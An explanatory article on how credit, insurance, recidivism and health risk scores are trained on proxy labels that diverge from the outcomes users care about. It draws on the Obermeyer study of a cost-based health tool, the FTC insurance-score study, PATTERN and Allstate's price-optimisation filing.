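# When risk scores come apart from the outcomes they stand for: credit, insurance and recidivism tools

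## What credit, insurance and recidivism scores predict, and what they are used for

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the predicted chance, or the predicted size, of some event. A statistical model computes it from records about each person, such as past debts or past convictions. Lenders use risk scores to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Insurers use them to set premiums, judges consult them before deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial, and prison authorities use them to decide who can earn an earlier release. American retailers and finance companies began scoring their credit customers in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of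 Americans lived in places that used risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions.

These models are all trained on recorded events, such as missed payments, insurance claims or arrests. The institution usually cares about something slightly different, and often nobody has a record of it.

### From purpose to decision

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses a parole example to show the steps from a goal to a decision. A parole board wants to release prisoners who will not reoffend. Its actuary gathers data on earlier parolees but cannot find out which of them reoffended, because the police do not catch everyone and courts convict some innocent people. She instead uses whether each parolee returned with a new conviction within five years. An algorithm looks for patterns linking that record to age, education and similar attributes, and the resulting model sorts new applicants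 for parole.

The board's purpose is safe release. The target outcome, Y, is what the user of the score wants to know or change, in this case reoffending. The developer trains the model to predict a recorded event in place of Y. This event is the proxy label, Y′, and here it is reconviction within five years. The score is the model's estimate of Y′, and the decision is whatever the board does with the score, usually by setting a cutoff.

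Liu and colleagues stress that introducing a score changes how officials decide, and therefore what happens to people, yet developers mostly test these systems on predictive accuracy alone.

### A credit score: serious delinquency

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a particular loan. The best-known US credit score, from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), instead ranks people by their likelihood of serious delinquency on any of their credit accounts, typically over the next 18 to 24 months, according to the Federal Reserve Board. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus that sell the score, describes the predicted outcome as becoming more than 90 days delinquent in the next 24 months.

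"Any account" means that a neglected store card counts against a mortgage applicant. A default in the third year falls outside the window. Someone who is three months late and then pays in full gets the same label as someone who never pays again.

To build the score, developers take two snapshots of the same people's credit files. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* sets them 24 months apart: the earlier file supplies the predictors, and the later one shows whether the person turned out a "good" or a "bad" payer. The Federal Reserve Board fills in the rest. A traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500 bads in the sample. Developers cut each predictor into ranges (for example, using over 90% of one's credit limit, 50% to 90%, or less) and fit a logistic regression, which has the form

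log (chance of good ÷ chance of bad) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where the x's mark which range a person falls in and the w's are weights estimated from the data. The weights become points, the points add up, and a final step rescales the total, to 300–850 for the common FICO score. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen predictors. Developers then test it on a "hold-out" sample, people whose files played no part in the fitting.

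A score of 640 is therefore not itself a probability, so users estimate the risk from how people with similar scores behaved in the past. According to FICO figures that the Federal Reserve Board reported in 2007, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1% among those scoring 760 or above. Each lender chooses its own cutoff and interest rates.

### An insurance score: claims and loss ratios

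Car and home insurers also buy scores built from credit files. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a page updated in March 2026 by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, explains that these scores estimate how likely someone is to file a claim, not to repay a loan. FICO estimates that about 95% of auto insurers and 85% of home insurers use them where the law allows. Insurers use the scores to help decide whether to offer cover and what to charge, though most states forbid them to refuse a policy or raise a premium on the score alone.

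Insurance scores were first built to predict different outcomes, and not always the likelihood of a claim. According to a 2007 report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Fair Isaac's 1993 home insurance score predicted the likelihood of a claim. Its 1995 auto score and a rival product from ChoicePoint predicted the loss ratio, which is claims paid out divided by premiums received. The two measures can rank the same customers differently. A driver who costs $600 on a $1,000 premium has a loss ratio of 0.6, and so does a driver who costs $1,200 on a $2,000 premium, so a loss-ratio score treats them alike. The score picks out customers who cost more than the insurer's existing prices allow for. This makes it useful for adjusting those prices, but less useful as a general measure of dangerous driving.

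The method resembles credit scoring. Developers take policies with known losses over a stretch of time, the "exposure period", and relate those losses to the customer's credit file at its start. The FTC found that the scores did predict both the number of auto claims and their total cost. It also found too little evidence to say why, so insurers rely on a correlation whose cause was unsettled, and on that correlation lasting. (Some health tools use medical cost as their label, in place of health need.)

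### A recidivism tool: rearrest or return to custody

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US federal prison system to assess every prisoner's risk, which led to PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. The National Institute of Justice says the tool is meant to assess people's "risk of engaging in crime" after release. The outcome it predicts is narrower than this in some ways and wider in others. The institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines general recidivism as any return to federal prison custody, or any rearrest, within three years of release. The definition excludes arrests for traffic offences other than drunk driving. A separate measure of violent recidivism covers only rearrest for an act of violence.

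The tool has four versions, covering general and violent recidivism for men and for women. Each adds up points for items such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and programmes completed. On the general scale for men, 6 to 39 points means "low" risk and 40 to 54 means "medium". Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violent scale earn another five days.

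Rearrest is the proxy for offending here, and officials could choose a different one. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction label that might replace rearrest.

### Ranking and level: ten borrowers

A risk score can be judged by its calibration and by how well it ranks people. A score is well calibrated if predicted rates match observed rates among people with the same score. For example, if a model gives a hundred people a 20% risk, about twenty of them should have the event. Ranking is measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the score ranks a random person who had the event above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

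The ten borrowers below are invented. The doubled score is the original score with every figure multiplied by two.

| Borrower | Original score: stated risk | Doubled score: stated risk | 90 days late within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | No |
| B | 10% | 20% | No |
| C | 10% | 20% | No |
| D | 10% | 20% | No |
| E | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| F | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| G | 40% | 80% | Yes |
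| H | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| I | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| J | 40% | 80% | No |

Five borrowers fell behind and five did not, which makes 25 pairs of one late payer and one on-time payer. The late payer had the higher stated risk in 16 pairs, the two were tied in eight, and the on-time payer had the higher stated risk in one (E and J). If each tie counts as half, the AUC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80. Doubling every stated risk does not change the order, so both scores have an AUC of 0.80.

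The two scores differ greatly in calibration. One in five of borrowers A to E fell behind, as did four in five of F to J. The doubled score matches these rates, while the original score predicts half of each. This makes no difference to a lender with money for only five loans, which would choose A to E with either score. But a lender that accepts anyone with a risk under 50% would accept all ten using the original score, and half of them would fall behind.

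The industry's usual accuracy measures have the same limitation. VantageScore (2017), FICO's main competitor, advertises its model with the Gini statistic, usually defined as twice the AUC minus one and here multiplied by 100. It reports values from 68.4 for new instalment loans to 84.0 for existing mortgages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic is the widest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of bads and the share of goods that score below it. According to FICO, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy most ordinary US mortgages from lenders, named K-S as their accuracy measure when they invited new credit scores in 2020. Both versions of the ten-borrower score have a Gini of 60 and a K-S of 60.

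Score levels also shift when a lender switches to a different scoring product. The New York Fed moved its household debt data from one credit score to another in 2026. Haughwout, Lee and colleagues warn in *Methodology Update* (2026) that a 720 on the old score may not be equivalent to a 720 on the new one, although both run from 300 to 850.

Real scores tend to have errors both in how they rank people and in the level of risk they assign. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, tested a widely used credit score on a million US households and found a respectable average AUC of about 0.85. But they estimated that the score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their probability of default. Among "subprime" borrowers, 22% behaved like the safer category above and 15% like the riskier one below. The 41% estimate uses their own machine-learning model as the benchmark.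 Part of the mismatch is due to ranking errors, since that model reached an AUC of 0.91 with the same kind of credit-file data. PATTERN has an AUC between 0.745 and 0.776, and it also has errors in the level of risk it assigns. The National Institute of Justice found that its general tools overpredict recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

### Divergence

Divergence is a gap between what users take a score to say about Y and what is true of Y among people with that score. Write r(s) for the rate of Y that users believe goes with score s, and E[Y | s] for the actual rate. Then

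r(s) − E[Y | s] = (r(s) − E[Y′ | s]) + (E[Y′ | s] − E[Y | s])

Anyone with the records can measure r(s) − E[Y′ | s], the calibration error on the proxy label. Measuring the gap between the label and the target, E[Y′ | s] − E[Y | s], takes more than data on Y′, however much of it there is.

Suppose the lender in the example cares about money it never gets back, and that F and G, though 90 days late, later paid in full. Among borrowers F to J, the doubled score of 80% exactly matches the share who were late, but only 40% failed to repay. A lender who reads the score as the chance of a loss therefore overestimates it by 40 percentage points. The original score of 40% is badly calibrated on lateness but matches the loss rate in this group by luck, which it would be unwise to count on.

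Ordinary inaccuracy is different from divergence. Borrower E fell behind despite a stated risk of 20% on the doubled score, but this is consistent with the score, which implied that one in five such borrowers would fall behind. A score that gave all ten borrowers a 50% risk of lateness would be correct about the group but useless for choosing among them, with an AUC of 0.5. Five people are also far too few to establish a rate, whereas the PATTERN review used 40,293.

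Divergence can enter at several points along the chain:

- The label. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, point out that a model can look accurate on rearrest and be quite inaccurate on crime.
- The sample. FICO looked at people who had debts in collection or adverse public records but no earlier credit account. Only 18.8% of them built up enough repayment history in the next two years to earn a label, probably because lenders had checked their income or assets first. FICO argues that a model fitted to those few would flatter the other 81.2%. It has a commercial reason to say so, as VantageScore sells itself on scoring 30 to 35 million more people, but the reasoning is sound.
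- People's responses. Once a score brings rewards, borrowers, lenders and insurers can work on whatever feeds it. A borrower who shifts a balance just before applying may look safer and be no better able to pay.
- Changed conditions. In August 2007 the Federal Reserve Board wrote that credit-scoring models had proved robust over differing economic conditions. Albanesi and Vamossy found that the AUC of the score they tested dropped notably during the crisis of 2007–2009.
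- The decision itself. The reoffending rate among prisoners whom a model marks as safe, and whom the board therefore releases, is not the rate one would see if the board released everybody. Tschantz writes the difference as conditioning on a prediction versus intervening on it. Supervision, bail terms or a higher interest rate can also alter the very outcome that the score was meant to foresee.

The term "proxy discrimination" uses "proxy" in a different sense, to mean an input, such as a postcode, that lets a model recover a forbidden attribute, such as race. Tschantz distinguishes the two senses and expressly excludes the use of reconviction to stand in for reoffending from the proxies he is concerned with. A score can have either problem without the other. The FTC tested whether insurance scores acted as proxies for race or ethnicity. Using scores raised the average predicted risk of African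 Americans by 10%. When the FTC added controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its models, the rise was still 8.9%, so it attributed only about 1.1 points to the score acting as a stand-in for race or ethnicity. For Hispanics the figure was 0.7 points. The test measured risk by the total cost of claims filed, and it could not have detected a fault in that measure.

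## Health cost used as a measure of health need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy risk scores to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The target outcome is health need, but the tools are usually trained to predict medical cost as a proxy.

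Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to the tool's inputs, scores and training label, and to records of how sick the patients turned out to be.

### The test at one hospital

The sample included 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all treated at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were on risk-based contracts, under which the provider typically bears some of the cost of care. Of these patients, 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

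The tool used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race) to predict total medical spending in the current year. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme patients above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who used further information to consider whether to enrol them.

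Let R be the risk score and Y a patient's health, which Obermeyer and colleagues measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. With W for White patients and B for Black patients, their test for the absence of bias is

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick on average. This test only compares the two groups, so a score that tracked need equally badly in both would pass. It does not measure the whole gap between cost and need, because dollars and illnesses have no common unit.

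The tool underestimated Black patients' health needs relative to White patients'. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes severity, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

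The researchers then simulated a list without the gap. Starting with everyone above the 97th percentile, they replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used each patient's actual health during the year, which nobody knows when the score is calculated, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

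### Accurate about cost

The score was calibrated on cost across Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences of 3% and 4% are small next to the 26% gap in chronic conditions. Checking the tool against cost, its label, would therefore have missed the problem, which was the mismatch between cost and health need, the target.

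### Why equal illness produced unequal cost

Sicker people cost more on average, which makes cost a plausible proxy for health need, but the relationship between cost and illness differs by race. In the sample studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of active chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held constant the particular conditions instead of their number. Black patients cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, but they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 conditions against 1.2.

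This is label bias, which Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define formally. Write A for the group a person belongs to. When the target causes the label, as illness causes medical spending, the label is unbiased if

Y′ ⊥ A | Y

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among equally ill people, knowing someone's race should not help predict their cost, but in the hospital's data it did.

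In a hypothetical case, a White patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, but next year the White patient's care will cost $12,000 and the Black patient's $10,200. A perfect cost forecast would rank the White patient higher, so a Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, Mhasawade and colleagues found that giving the model each patient's race evened out the cost forecasts but widened the gap in illness.

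In the hospital data, Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The data do not show why less money was spent on Black patients overall, so Obermeyer and colleagues take their explanations from earlier research. Poorer patients, even with insurance, may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or through patients' mistrust of the health system. The best evidence they cite for this is a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the provider was Black.

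### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label mattered by training three new models on the same patients, with the same method and without race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table gives results for the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

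| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but a buyer comparing only the first three columns might see little reason to prefer one model over another. The 26.7% is a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what changing the label can achieve, because it comes from a working model that has to predict illness in advance.

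The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this work. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label, an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

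The study did not name the tool, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In a reply quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading. Its reason was that the score is only one of many things a health system should consider, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

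The hospital's enrolment records show how far doctors' judgement corrected the score's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the hospital's enrolment rate for that band, would have given 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%, so judgement could have corrected the score much more than it did at this hospital.

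### Need or cost

The case against the tool, and against others like it, rests on four premises:

1. Places in the programme should go to the patients with the greatest health need.
2. Those patients benefit most from it.
3. The number of active chronic conditions is a fair measure of need.
4. What happened at one hospital happens elsewhere.

An insurer that funds care management to limit spending has good reason to want a forecast of spending. It could argue that cost is therefore its target outcome, so predicting cost involves no label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues partly agree. They call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, since one aim of the programme is to reduce costs and the most expensive patients might well benefit most.

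Total cost looks like the wrong label even for a payer trying to save money, because the payer needs to find spending it can prevent. According to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of that cost in its highest-scoring group, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. That group was also 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the total-cost model.

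The conflict remains. Someone who is ill but rarely sees a doctor costs the payer little, and enrolling that person may well raise spending for a year or two. A payer that cares only about next year's bill could knowingly prefer the cost score. That preference is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with how the product is sold. On its product page *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, as it stood in September 2024, Optum offers to identify the people "who will benefit most" from such programmes.

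The study does not test the second premise, that the neediest patients benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that identifying who benefits most is a causal question, and that health systems avoid it by assuming the neediest do. Patients with great need may benefit little, for example when an illness is too advanced for closer attention to help. Using a cost score to pick patients for the programme relies on a similar assumption about the most expensive patients, so dropping the premise would not justify using cost as a label. It would weaken the claim that the patients swapped into the simulated list should have had the places.

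### What condition counts miss

A count of illnesses gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and it includes only recorded illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, their counts are too low, and the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than 4.8 illnesses against 3.8. The blood pressure and laboratory readings partly avoid these problems because they measure severity directly, although doctors choose whom to test.

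Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how often diagnoses are missing from medical records. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, tested participants' blood when they enrolled in 2006–2010, whether or not a doctor would have requested the tests. The researchers compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 people. Of the participants whose blood results were in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Some of these omissions may be sensible, since a doctor can decide that a borderline result needs no diagnosis. But even when a second test at least three months later was also abnormal, only 24% of people with unrecorded anaemia got a diagnosis or a relevant prescription within a year.

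Jeong and colleagues then trained models to pick out undiagnosed people worth testing. When they tested the 10% with the highest scores, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people whose blood results were in the disease range than models trained on the blood results. Switching from cost to recorded conditions therefore replaces one proxy label with another, which may be much better but still miss a good part of the illness.

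It is also unsafe to assume that illness goes unrecorded more often in disadvantaged groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the usual account, in which poor care and barriers to access leave vulnerable people underdiagnosed, but the British data showed the opposite pattern for anaemia. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, the share who got a record within five years was 14 percentage points higher for non-white than for white participants, and 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived.

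The diabetes results fitted the usual account better. Among non-white participants who had no diabetes diagnosis but whose blood results were in the diabetes range, the model trained on records selected 32% for testing, and the model trained on blood results selected 89%. But the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had blood results in the diabetes range. Jeong and colleagues add that HbA1c can be higher in Black and South Asian people at the same blood sugar level. This may explain some of the HbA1c gap in the American hospital data, but it would not explain the gap in blood pressure.

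None of this overturns the American result, because several measures with different weaknesses supported it. Together they are better evidence than the condition count alone.

### Beyond one hospital

This tool's fault also appeared in the manufacturer's national dataset, so it was not limited to the hospital studied. There is good evidence that some other scores trained on cost do not have this fault.

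Milliman, an actuarial firm, sells a competing set of models called MARA. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) ran a version of the hospital test on two MARA models that predict medical and prescription cost. They used 2016 and 2017 data on 135,247 Black Medicare patients and an equal number of White Medicare patients of similar ages. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores on one model, White patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients had 21.5. On the other model, both groups averaged 22.1. Milliman used a much broader list of conditions than the hospital did, so the two sets of counts are not comparable. When the researchers redrew the sample 10,000 times, the difference between Black and White patients never exceeded 5%.

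Milliman was testing its own product, and it counted conditions from insurance claims, the same kind of record used to calculate the score. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their analysis does not capture undiagnosed illnesses. They also lacked the laboratory readings that supported the hospital study.

They suggest that the models did well because Milliman's MARA does not use a patient's past costs and makes little use of procedure codes, so low past spending does not directly lower the score. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their descriptive figures suggest another explanation. The Black and White patients in the age-matched sample had almost the same number of conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, yet the Black patients cost more, at $978 a month against $915. At the hospital, Black patients had cost less than equally sick White patients. If that gap was absent from the Medicare sample,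 using cost as the label would introduce much less bias, whatever the model's inputs. A cost label may be badly biased in one insured population and nearly harmless in another, so a buyer would have to check for bias among its own patients.

### Work on choosing labels

That check requires a second measure of need that the buyer trusts more than cost. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased label to expose a biased one, and they leave open what to do when none is available. For the hospital data, they assume that chronic conditions are an unbiased label.

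*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare candidate labels on a small sample before building a full model. The method, AEquity, separates patients with a given label, such as "high cost", by race. For each group, it trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and then reconstructs them. It uses how quickly the reconstruction error shrinks as the sample grows to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the group's patterns. A large difference in this estimate between groups suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patient in each.

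A test of AEquity used the three labels from the hospital experiment and 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the two groups differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. Among patients at high risk by chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed with all three labels, though the difference was smallest for chronic conditions.

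AEquity thus reached the same ranking of labels as the original experiment, using about 3% of the available data. However, it measures similarity between groups, so it would miss a label that was equally wrong about both. Gulamali and colleagues note that when the method finds a distorted label, somebody still has to produce a better one, which takes expertise and can be slow and expensive.

Others would question the proxy before anyone trains a model. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, propose ten prompts for ethics committees and journal reviewers. One asks whether a proxy could reflect access, cost or referral patterns instead of the intended clinical condition. They argue that a conventional validity check would have cleared the hospital tool, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care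 people use. This is true if the reviewer defines the target as use of care. If the target is need, an ordinary validity check would test whether cost tracks need equally well in every group, which is essentially what Obermeyer and colleagues did. The prompts would still be useful for making developers name the target.

### Cost-trained tools in 2026

Two New York State regulators responded to the hospital study within days. On 25 October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*). Optum was still advertising Impact Pro in 2024, but an advertisement does not show which label the current version uses.

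Firmer evidence about the market as a whole comes from California, the most populous US state, where the Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. Private health plans manage the care of many members, and each has had its own way of identifying those at high risk. DHCS's *RSST Transparency Executive Summary* lists "a narrow focus on cost or utilization" among the problems with current methods, and describes many existing models as proprietary and opaque. Models based on cost or use of care were therefore still common in California when DHCS set out to replace them in 2025.

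The agency's own score, RSST (Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering), rates every Medi-Cal member each month. It predicts poor health outcomes, social risks and underuse, which means that someone with known health risks is likely to go without recommended care. Low use of services can therefore raise a member's RSST score, whereas it tends to lower a score based on cost. DHCS's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) reports that underuse was one of the strongest reasons for a high-risk rating in the first version, especially among adults. Because underuse is defined in terms of known risks, the score can still miss people whose illnesses nobody has recorded.

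According to DHCS's *About RSST*, health plans will have to assess everyone rated high risk by the state score. They will have at least six months from July 2026 to prepare, and they may keep using their own tools to find additional members.

Maryland has also moved away from total cost for at least one purpose. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) covers the models behind the state's primary care programme, one of which predicts avoidable hospital admissions. The codebook defines these using a federal list of conditions for which good outpatient care can often prevent admission. This measure resembles the avoidable-cost label in the hospital experiment, but it counts admissions instead of dollars, so a patient whose hospital stay costs less does not look less in need.

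## Insurance pricing and coverage tools: claims, customer behaviour and length of stay

A car insurer's problem is simpler than that of a health system that buys a cost score to learn about illness, because the insurer wants to predict the same claims it pays and records. Y and Y′ are therefore nearly the same when the insurer uses a score only to estimate claims. They differ more when people treat the score as a measure of how well someone drives, or when the price also depends on something other than claims.

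### Credit scores and car claims

The FTC's 2007 study of credit-based insurance scores examined car insurance policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. Five insurers with a combined 27% of the market supplied policy details, claims and a ChoicePoint score for the first person named on each policy. FTC staff sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score and compared how much the insurers had paid out for each group.

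For property damage liability, which covers damage a driver does to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers as on the highest-scoring tenth. After adjusting for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was 1.7 for property damage, 2.2 for injuries to other people and about 2.0 for collision damage to the driver's own car. The differences arose mostly because low scorers filed more claims, rather than larger ones. Such a score helps an insurer price a large group but is little help in predicting any one driver's claims, because even the lowest-scoring tenth made only 12 collision claims a year per hundred cars.

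FTC staff repeated the comparison using a separate claims database, to which most major insurers contribute, and found a broadly similar pattern. In the six months after the study period, the link between scores and claims was much weaker for collision and somewhat weaker for property damage. The FTC suggested that scores may become less predictive as they age.

The score therefore predicted claims, its stated outcome. It is harder to tell whether it also tracks careful driving. Someone short of money may claim for a small dent that a richer driver would pay to fix, in which case the score would predict claims without predicting accidents. That cannot be the whole explanation, because low scorers also generated more property damage claims, which the other driver normally makes. Low scorers may also drive more miles or be less cautious in general.

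The FTC could test only one explanation for the link between scores and claims, that people with low scores spend less on maintaining their cars. If this were the main cause, the link should nearly disappear for new cars. The ratio between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths was 1.81 for cars from 1992 or earlier and still 1.68 for those from 1997 onwards, so maintenance explains little of the link.

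### Disputes over the data and over fairness

One of the FTC's five commissioners rejected the study's data in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (Harbour, 2007). She objected that the insurers had volunteered the records and that nobody could verify them independently. The sample also contained too few poor and minority drivers, which the staff had corrected for with statistical weighting. She wanted the FTC to use its legal power to compel insurers to provide the data. The majority answered that the critical question was whether the data were reliable, however the agency had obtained them (FTC, 2007).

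Harbour's criticism casts more doubt on the exact ratios than on whether a link exists. She cited a set of Texas studies as a better model because they used far more detailed records, and they also found that insurers paid out less on customers with higher scores. The FTC told Congress that it would order the nine largest home insurers to provide data for a follow-up study. A bigger problem today is that the policies in the car insurance study are 25 years old, so it is weak evidence of how well current scores predict.

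The scores differed greatly by race, with 26% of African Americans and 19% of Hispanics in the lowest-scoring tenth. But within each racial and ethnic group, people with lower scores generally cost more in claims. The FTC's staff tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims effectively with smaller racial gaps, though the FTC did not rule out that someone else could succeed.

Insurers argue that premiums should match expected claims. By that standard, the FTC's data give little sign that insurers were overcharging Black and Hispanic customers. For every $100 in premiums, insurers paid $80 in claims to Black customers and $81 to Hispanic customers, compared with $62 to non-Hispanic white customers. However, insurers probably set most of those premiums without credit scores, so the figures do not show what happened once scores came into general use.

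Critics argue that predicting claims is not enough to justify using credit scores to price insurance. Consumer Reports, in *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007), called it unfair to charge people with spotless driving records more because of their credit. In a joint statement with other groups, the Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that if insurers don't have to explain a correlation, they could price policies by hair colour. Insurers would have reason to do that only if hair colour predicted claims, but the objection applies to any trait that predicts claims for no known reason. More claims data cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could agree that credit scores predict claims and still disagree about whether insurers should use them. By 2006, California, Massachusetts and Hawaii had effectively banned credit scores from car insurance pricing.

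### Pricing by likelihood of leaving

An insurer can also predict whether a customer will leave if the price rises. Price optimisation means setting prices partly on that prediction. If c is the expected cost of a customer's claims, p is the price and q(p) is the chance that the customer renews at that price, the insurer's expected profit, ignoring other costs, is

q(p) × (p − c)

Suppose two drivers are each expected to cost $800 a year in claims. Both have a 90% chance of renewing at $1,000, for an expected profit of $180 each. At $1,200, the first driver still has an 85% chance of renewing, but the second has only a 30% chance. The higher price raises the expected profit to $340 on the first driver but cuts it to $120 on the second. An insurer maximizing profit would therefore charge the first driver $200 more for the same expected claims.

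Most US states bar car insurers from charging different prices to customers with similar risks, so a premium that depends on q as well as c no longer measures what the law requires it to.

The best public evidence of how this might work comes from a plan that Allstate, a large US insurer, submitted to Maryland's regulator in 2013. The Markup (2020), a news site, analysed the filing with Consumer Reports. The filing gave three six-month prices for each of 92,792 policies: the current premium, the premium indicated by Allstate's new risk model, and the premium it proposed to charge. The proposed premium included a personal adjustment based partly on "retention models". These estimated how likely a customer was to stay, using dozens of inputs such as the current premium, earlier price changes and the customer's insurance score.

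| Proposed change | Share of policies | Change indicated by the risk model | Size of proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 52.5% | Median cut of $150.04 | Median cut of $1.92, and never more than 0.5% |
| Small increase | 45.5% | Median rise of 21.8% | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 2.0% | Rise of $381 or more | 9.5% to 20% |

Everyone in the large-increase group was already paying at least $1,883.97, more than twice the overall median. The Markup fitted a regression that reproduced the proposed prices almost exactly. Each extra dollar of current premium added 94 cents to the proposed premium, while each extra dollar of risk-based premium added only 12 cents.

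That does not prove that Allstate was charging people more because they were unlikely to leave. Any gradual move to new prices would keep prices close to the old ones, which came from an earlier risk model. The filing also did not give each customer's predicted chance of staying, so The Markup had to infer the effect from the prices.

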